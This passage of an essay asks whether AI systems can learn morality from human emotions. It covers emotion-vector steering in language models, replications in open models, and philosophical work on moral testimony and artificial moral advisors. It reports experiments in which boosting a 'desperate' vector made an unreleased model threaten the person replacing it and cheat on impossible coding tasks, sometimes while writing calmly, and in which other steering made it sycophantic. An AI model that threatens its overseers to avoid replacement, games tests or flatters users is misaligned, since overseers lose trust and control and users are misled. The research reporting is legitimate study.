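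In this example, the model's representation of fear responded to the danger the user was in, as an experienced nurse's alarm would, and not to his mood, which was cheerful. This is the best evidence so far that a machine can learn from human writing which situations call for which emotions, and apply that knowledge even when the person in the situation feels something else.

Danger is different from wrongness, though, and the man with the paracetamol hasn't wronged anyone. In a more relevant example, a model was asked to help a game company keep young, poorer players engaged when they were already spending heavily. The vector for "angry" was active while the model worked out what was objectionable about the request. This is the kind of case that would support the proposal, but the model had already described the request as concerning, so the representation of anger may have followed the judgment.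 Psychologists have also had trouble telling whether people's emotions precede or follow their moral judgments.

Unlike a person's mood, the vectors respond to whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. The researchers found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant, though they can't rule one out.

### Turning the feelings up and down

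The researchers could also strengthen an emotion by adding some of its vector to the model's numbers while it worked, or weaken it by subtracting some, a technique called *steering*. They first used it to change the model's preferences between 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping somebody defraud old people. The model compared the activities in pairs, and each activity received an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would then have about a 77% chance with "blissful" strengthened, or 15% with "hostile" strengthened.

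Steering also changed how the model behaved. In one test, it played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and could threaten the person responsible. An early version that Anthropic never released made the threat 22% of the time. It did so 72% of the time when "desperate" was strengthened, and never when "desperate" was weakened or "calm" was strengthened. In another test, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements, and could either admit failure or cheat. It cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" at its weakest and about 70% at its strongest.

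Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made threats less common, so pleasantness doesn't explain these results. Weakening "nervous" made threats more common, and the model then expressed fewer moral reservations. That fits Hutton's suggestion that unease can work as a warning. Strengthening "loving", "happy" or "calm" also made the model more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, while weakening them made it needlessly harsh. A hospital that tried to make its robot kinder in this way might also make it less honest about scans.

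The model sometimes cheated under the influence of "desperate" while writing in a composed, methodical tone. Anyone who judged its state from its words would have missed the cause of the cheating.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence the model's behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people's. They stress that the findings don't show that the model feels anything. A representation of fear can help a model predict what a frightened character will say, whether or not the model feels fear itself.

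### Other models, and some doubts

Outsiders can't repeat the study on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' internal numbers. But Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the same procedure with Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google that had only been pretrained. As in Claude, the biggest difference among Gemma's emotion vectors was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Both models' ordering of emotions on this scale matched people's ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.72 for Gemma and 0.81 for Claude). The second-biggest difference in Gemma matched people's ratings of arousal about as well as it had in Claude, but only in some parts of the model and only when all 171 emotions were included, so Hollowell doesn't count that as a successful replication.

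Because Gemma had no post-training, its representations of emotion must come from predicting text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors behaved similarly before and after post-training. This supports the idea that a model can learn a good deal about emotions from ordinary human writing alone.

Some of what language models learn from how people write about feelings is rather shallow. Hollowell found that Gemma's initial representations of single words, before the model takes context into account, already correlated at 0.48 with people's ratings of pleasantness. Emotion vectors can also respond to the wrong things. About half of them responded most strongly to a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a minor word like "the". A patent for a combustion engine was among the passages that most strongly activated the vectors for both "desperate" and "surprised". Most of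 the vectors picked out emotional passages well enough, but they were poor at locating the emotion within a passage, which matters for working out what the emotion was about.

Hollowell did not test whether the vectors affect Gemma's behaviour. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in every size of model it tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, so Claude is not the only model that can be influenced this way. It did not repeat the tests of threats and cheating, so those results remain Anthropic's findings about its own model. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts the evidence for emotion *concepts* in language models but denies that these amount to complete artificial emotions.

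### Information or bias?

The emotional associations in language models can act as both information and bias. When the representation of fear rises with the dose of paracetamol, it carries information about the situation. When researchers strengthen the "desperate" vector and the model starts to cheat, the task hasn't changed, so the emotion is acting as a bias, like incidental emotion in people. The same vector can presumably do either, depending on what activated it. However, steering a model this way is a much more drastic intervention than exposing a person to a bad smell, and we can't infer from the size of its effects how easily an irrelevant remark in an ordinary conversation would sway a model.

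The experiments with added emotions are harder to classify because the descriptions left out what each emotion was about. Researchers could fix this by stating the cause. For example, the nurse could be overjoyed because her sister had a baby that morning, or because she has always disliked the patient whose results she is about to read out. If a model treated emotion as moral information, joy about the baby would not change its judgment of her, but joy about the patient's results would make it harsher. If it had learned only that pleasant words go with approval, it would be more lenient in both versions.

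Steering would also let researchers test whether a model needs its representations of emotion to notice what is wrong. They could describe the amber lamps without mentioning privacy, ask the model what is wrong with them, and then ask again after weakening its representations of "indignant" and "sympathetic". This would roughly resemble the studies of brain injury, but the researchers could reverse the change afterwards, and nobody would have picked out the relevant facts beforehand. If the weakened model overlooked the patients but could still answer questions about paracetamol, Little's view that people notice more when they care would have a parallel in a machine. If it still said that the lamps reveal who is infectious, it would be relying on something other than those representations, even if it first learned why revealing this matters from stories about people who minded.

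## Does a machine that learns from our feelings know what is right?

Suppose a language model objects to the amber lamps for the right reason, having learned from thousands of stories that people hate others finding out about their illnesses, and the hospital takes the lamps down. It hardly matters to these patients whether the model knew that the lamps were wrong or only that people would object to them. But the difference matters when people object to things that aren't wrong, or have stopped objecting to things that are.

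### From what people feel to what is right

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes several ways engineers could avoid writing down moral principles. A machine could imitate a moral expert, infer values from large amounts of human data, or compete in a simulated society where the most moral agents survive. Learning from feelings is a similar method. Gabriel argues that none of these methods avoids moral evaluation. Somebody still has to choose the expert, decide whether the data should include sociopaths and fundamentalists, or say what makes one agent more moral than another. The gap between "is" and "ought" remains, because people could be mistaken in what they do or believe.

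They could also be mistaken in what they feel, and better prediction doesn't help with that. Suppose people's feelings lead them to the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time, and a model predicts their verdict correctly 95% of the time, whether or not they are right. The model is right when it matches a correct verdict, and also when it fails to match an incorrect one:

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

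| How often the model predicts people's verdict | Model right, if people are right 80% of the time | Model right, if people are right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 26% |
| 95% | 77% | 23% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% |

A model that predicts people's verdicts perfectly is right only as often as they are. Where a shared prejudice makes people mostly wrong, as in the last column, predicting them more accurately makes the model's own verdicts worse.

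Feelings could be useful evidence even if Gabriel's argument is right. A high temperature is a good reason to suspect an infection, though a doctor can't deduce one from it. If moral empiricists are right that a person can learn that something is wrong from a fitting emotion, a machine could learn it from a record of that emotion. But doctors can check for an infection in other ways, whereas the machine faces Hutton's difficulty of telling which emotions are fitting.

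Some sentimentalists would reply that there is no gap between predicting our responses and predicting what is right, as long as the responses have been properly corrected. The philosopher Roderick Firth gave a well-known theory of this kind in 1952. As Giubilini and Savulescu describe it in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), a moral statement is one to which an *ideal observer* would react in a certain way, for example with approval. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once. He is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and otherwise a normal person. If wrong acts are just those that this observer would disapprove of, a machine that predicted his disapproval would be predicting what is wrong.

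A machine could make some of these corrections without taking a moral view. Learning from people who know how things turned out would supply some of the observer's knowledge, and learning from people with nothing to gain would supply some of his disinterest.

Other corrections need a moral view. A visitor who recoils when a gay couple kiss may not be missing any facts, and he has nothing to gain from recoiling. Firth could say that he is too passionate, or that he isn't normal, but in a town where everybody recoils he is perfectly normal. Someone has to decide that his reaction doesn't count. Firth's observer has to know everything because any rule about which facts are morally relevant would have assumed part of what the theory was meant to explain. An engineer with a finite machine can't avoid choosing. (Critics also ask why the observer disapproves. If he has a good reason, it seems to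 be the reason that makes the act wrong, and his disapproval adds nothing.)

Gabriel answers the question of who should do the correcting by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, instead of trying to identify the true moral theory. This seems sensible for a hospital, which could ask patients as well as staff what its robot should be allowed to say. But it only addresses who has the right to decide, since people can agree on fair terms and still be wrong about what they should do.

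The training method can also introduce a moral theory that nobody chose. Gabriel doubts what he calls the *simple thesis*, that engineers can first work out how to make machines follow values and then load whichever values they like. Reinforcement learning aims for the highest total reward, so it fits naturally with act-utilitarianism. It fits less well with rights, because other people's benefits can't simply outweigh a right. A hospital where everyone believes in patients' rights could therefore end up with a robot that only adds up feelings.

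### Taking morality on trust

If people's reactions to some kind of case are reliable, a machine that relies on them resembles a person who takes moral claims on somebody else's word. The philosopher Alison Hills discussed such people in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her main example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

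Hills thinks that *moral understanding* requires a group of abilities, which a nurse or a robot might show on the ward as follows.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See the point when a colleague says that strangers could hear |
| Explain the matter in your own words | Tell a new porter why results are private |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Learn that strangers can hear and the patient hasn't agreed, and conclude that reading aloud would be wrong |
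| Do the same in a similar case | Learn what the amber lamps show, and conclude that they are wrong too |
| Give the right reason for a known conclusion | Say that the announcement was wrong because of who heard it, not because it was loud |
| Do the same in a similar case | Say that the lamps are wrong because of what they reveal, not because they are ugly |

A model trained only on ratings of pleasantness could manage some of the third and fourth rows but couldn't explain anything. Language models do much better. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, a question disguised as a trolley problem, in which a kindergarten teacher with one sweet could give it to one child or to five children in another room. ChatGPT advised the teacher on how to be fair to all six children instead of treating this as a choice between one and five. When Fu described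 an act of plagiarism, ChatGPT identified the dishonesty and suggested withdrawing the paper and apologising. A few conversations are weak evidence, but current models are more capable than GPT-4 was.

A model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could be swayed by an irrelevant pattern, such as the correct answer always being option A in the examples they saw, and then give plausible reasons that didn't mention it. This is a good reason to distrust their explanations, but it doesn't clearly distinguish them from people, who according to Haidt usually find reasons for their moral judgments after making them.

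Hills values understanding partly because it lets a person do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and justify herself to others. Some philosophers think she overvalues it. Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that there is nothing wrong with relying on moral advice, which people sensibly seek when they have a stake in the answer or can't trust their own judgement. David Enoch argued in 2014 that if someone else is more likely to be right, refusing to defer to her exposes other people to a greater risk of being wronged. Most patients would likewise prefer a robot that keeps their secrets because it defers to someone else's judgement over one that understands privacy but sometimes fails to protect it.

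But patients also have a practical reason to want a robot to understand why it shouldn't read out diagnoses, since a robot that understood this might not have switched on the lamps.

A machine that learns from frowns is also worse off than Eleanor, whose friend thought about the question and vouched for an answer. A visitor who frowns hasn't asserted anything, and if asked, she might say she had been silly. A written verdict, or an emotion the person has had time to consider, is closer to testimony.

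### Adam and the app

Advice from a machine might be worth little even if it is accurate. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. With exceptional effort, the doctors can probably keep Zack alive for another ten years in poorer health. Otherwise he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack left no instructions. As a utilitarian philosopher, he argued for the greatest good of the greatest number, but he often favoured his own family. Adam consults a phone app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly.

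Something about Adam does seem shallow. We wouldn't say the same of a man who used an app to calculate his mortgage payments or let a mechanic diagnose his car. Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, concludes that moral problems belong to particular people in a way that problems in mathematics or engineering don't. If Adam comes to think he chose wrongly, his remorse will be about what he did, and having taken the best advice available won't comfort him.

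Sparrow also thinks the weight of moral advice depends on the life of the person who gives it. A woman who once had to make this decision about her own father may have advice worth hearing for Adam, while a glib stranger who uses the same words does not. Machines have no such lives, and they lack the faces and voices by which we judge whether someone is serious. Sparrow therefore thinks a machine can be neither wise nor foolish, and can advise us only in the way a book can.

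The example shows that Adam owed his father more thought, but not that the app was wrong, and Sparrow holds that moral questions have right and wrong answers. Much of what happens on a ward is also less personal than Adam's decision. Someone who has suffered little is still entitled to say that the robot shouldn't announce a diagnosis to strangers, and this would be good advice even if it came from a book.

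Sparrow denies that we can calculate how reliable a source of moral advice is. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that the history of slavery shows that majorities can be wrong. If we know that slavery was wrong, we can at least check whether an adviser gets slavery right.

His point about authority is more troubling for collections of emotional responses. A patient whose neighbours once overheard details of her illness through a curtain knows something about exposure that a passing visitor doesn't. If both rate the robot's announcement 2 out of 9, their responses count equally in the dataset. Recording what each person has been through would help, though Sparrow would probably say that her authority would be lost if it were turned into a number.

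### Can something that feels nothing have values?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a machine without feelings can't be a moral agent. A *moral zombie* acts just as a moral agent would but feels nothing, and Véliz thinks algorithms are roughly moral zombies. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the argument, a moral agent must be autonomous and morally responsible. Both require a kind of moral understanding that comes only from experiencing pleasure and pain, and algorithms have experienced neither. Véliz says that for something that feels nothing, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a number for how much it counts.

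That fairly describes many of the systems engineers have trained on feelings. It is also plausible that nobody can fully understand what is bad about torture without having been in pain. But many wrongs cause the victim no pain. Suppose the robot tells a porter about an anaesthetised man's illness, and the man never finds out. The robot has betrayed his confidence although he feels nothing, and it isn't obvious why someone would need to have felt pain to see this. Véliz could reply that you have to care about something before you can see why privacy matters, which brings us back to Little's claim about caring and moral concepts.

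The essay *Are current AIs moral agents?* denies that moral agency requires sentience, but it reaches the same conclusion about current AI systems by arguing that they can't bear moral responsibility on any of three major accounts of responsibility. This argument seems safer because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the machine. If the robot reveals something a patient told it in confidence, the patient can demand an explanation from the hospital, but it would make little sense to demand remorse from the robot.

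None of this rules out a machine that reliably gets moral questions right, much as a thermometer can show a fever without being able to practise medicine. Fu concludes that language models already engage in a form of moral cognition, even though they lack individual agency and emotions and aren't responsible for their verdicts as adults are. If a reliable ability to reach the truth is enough for knowledge, as Hutton's virtue reliabilism suggests, a machine could know that reading out a diagnosis on the ward is wrong, because it learns from people's considered reactions to such cases, which are probably reliable. Some philosophers would refuse to call this knowledge, because they doubt that a machine has beliefs.

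Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) claim in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* that all machines are psychopaths by default. Psychopathic people mostly give the usual answers about right and wrong, so the comparison suggests that we should worry less about what a machine knows than about what it does. In an example published by OpenAI and discussed by Fu, an early version of GPT-4 recognised that a request about killing people was harmful but answered it anyway, while the released version refused. Further training had changed the model's behaviour, and we can explain the change without supposing that the model had begun to care about the victims.

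Comparing a robot without empathy to a psychopathic person is also misleading, because the person has desires that other people's distress would normally restrain. The robot may have nothing that needs restraining, unless its training rewards it for something like keeping patients calm.

Somebody still has to be responsible. Sparrow assigns responsibility to the designers or users, even when they couldn't have anticipated the situation, and thinks this may be a strong reason not to use a machine where the stakes are high. Fu suggests we might understand a language model's accountability through theories of collective agency, such as those we apply to companies. Sparrow's answer is more useful to a patient who wants an apology, because the designers or users can give one.

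### Giving the machine feelings of its own

Gonier and colleagues think that moral decisions require empathy and that engineers should look to the brain for ways to build it into machines. They distinguish *cognitive empathy*, which is accurately understanding what someone else feels, from *emotional empathy*, which is sharing the feeling.

Gonier and colleagues imagine an AI system that calculates a 60% chance of human extinction if the population keeps growing at its present rate. To prevent this, it releases a virus that sterilises half of the people who catch it and does no other harm. Many people find this abhorrent. The researchers think most of them would reach that judgement by imagining the effect on themselves and the people they love, without using abstract principles. That may be true, but a machine wouldn't need empathy to reject the plan, because a rule against sterilising people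 without their consent would be enough.

Empathy would be more useful when there is neither a rule nor a record of how people have reacted before. Gonier and colleagues suggest that when a friend's child dies, the group of neurons that represents sadness joins the group that represents the friend, so you recognise the sadness as hers and may become sad too. A machine that did something similar could work out how each patient would feel about the amber lamps, even though nobody had ever complained about one.

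That requires only cognitive empathy, and the test with paracetamol suggests that language models already have some of it. Sharing the patients' feelings might give the robot a motive to help them, but could also make it favour whoever was nearest, or avoid giving bad news because the patient's distress would be unpleasant for it too.

Gonier and colleagues use two experiments to show that situations influence people more than principles do, but the results are also discouraging for the idea that a machine could learn what is right from our feelings. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, people gave a stranger what they thought were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. In the other study, seminary students were much less likely to stop for someone in need if they were late, even though some were on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan. Most of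 the participants in these studies presumably had normal empathy, and it didn't prevent them from giving the shocks or passing by someone in need.

If a machine really shared people's feelings, we would have to worry about its welfare. If a robot shared the distress of 20 patients a day, a company running 500 copies would create 10,000 episodes of distress daily. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2021 for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because it could lead to suffering. We might also be unable to tell whether a robot was suffering. Sparrow argues that no amount of output from a machine could settle whether that output accurately reflects an inner state. Gonier and colleagues suggest something like a Turing test for empathy, which would compare machines with ordinary people, but a test of behaviour couldn't distinguish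 a robot that shares a patient's grief from one that only predicts it.

If the robot can act well by predicting grief, there is no reason to take this risk. If it must feel real distress to act well, the hospital would have to justify inflicting that distress on the robot for the patients' benefit.

### An adviser that asks what you value

Giubilini and Savulescu propose, more modestly, to leave the choice of values to the user. Their *artificial moral advisor* would be software that tells people how to act on principles they already hold. Someone who cares about animals could ask it for a restaurant, and it would check how the meat on the menu was farmed. If users couldn't state their principles, the software would work out rules from their answers to questions about particular cases. Its advice would always amount to "if these are your principles, you should do this". A panel of experts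 would add *moral filters* so that the software never recommended killing or stealing, even in the rare cases where that might be right.

The adviser itself would have no emotions. Giubilini and Savulescu think that emotions mainly save us from calculating and draw our attention to what matters, and that software could do both jobs better. They admit that software couldn't replace the feeling of approval with which, in Hume's view, a person endorses advice, and that people also need emotion to act on advice.

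They do suggest a use for bodily signals. Sensors in clothing or contact lenses could warn people that their physical state may be distorting their judgement, for instance because low blood sugar has made them more aggressive. This is nearly the reverse of training a machine on emotional responses, since it treats a racing pulse as a reason to distrust a judgement. The sensor's task is also simpler, because it doesn't have to detect what the emotion is about. But this means it would give the same warning to a nurse who was angry about the lamps and one who had missed lunch.

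Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that the proposal misunderstands human psychology. People don't have a fixed set of values to enter into a machine. They work out what matters to them as situations arise, and they can change their minds quickly, as many did after watching the video of George Floyd's murder. Users are also never free of bias, so they can't enter their "true" values. And a filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wanted to support minority-owned businesses.

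Some of this variation is useful, because people have to respond to new circumstances. But a nurse who takes more care to protect the privacy of patients she likes would benefit from a machine that pointed this out.

People might not listen to an artificial moral adviser, however. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice will make people think. A utilitarian advised to give away half her income might decide to give a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Liu and colleagues expect people to accept the advice they already agree with and ignore the rest. An adviser that learned from these choices would gradually start telling people what they want to hear, much as ChatGPT did when OpenAI rewarded it for users' approval. People who followed the advice without thinking might lose the ability to judge for themselves.

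Liu and colleagues also raise the old puzzle that you can tell good moral advice from bad only if you already know what good advice is, in which case you hardly need the adviser. This seems too pessimistic. Many people who could not have solved a crossword clue can see that the answer is right once somebody explains it. A nurse may likewise miss what the lamps reveal but see the problem as soon as the adviser mentions it. But this works only if the adviser gives its reasons, which she would also need to gain the understanding that Eleanor lacked.

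Liu and colleagues say the most realistic version would be one for doctors. Medicine has trained ethicists, plenty of data, and four widely accepted principles: respect patients' choices, avoid harm, do good and be just. But Liu and colleagues also report that IBM's Watson, which Giubilini and Savulescu had cited as an example of software that helps doctors decide, gave unsafe recommendations for treating cancer and that IBM shelved it in 2020. Its only goal was to maximise how long patients survived without disease, so it couldn't allow for a patient who cared more about something else.

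Even if the nurse had listed privacy as a value, an adviser that relied on stated values could also miss the problem with the lamps if nobody had told it that a coloured light can reveal a diagnosis. Records of how people felt might help, because the adviser could tell her that similar things, such as the list in the lift, have upset patients, and ask whether the lamps have the same fault. She would still have to decide whether the patients were right to be upset.
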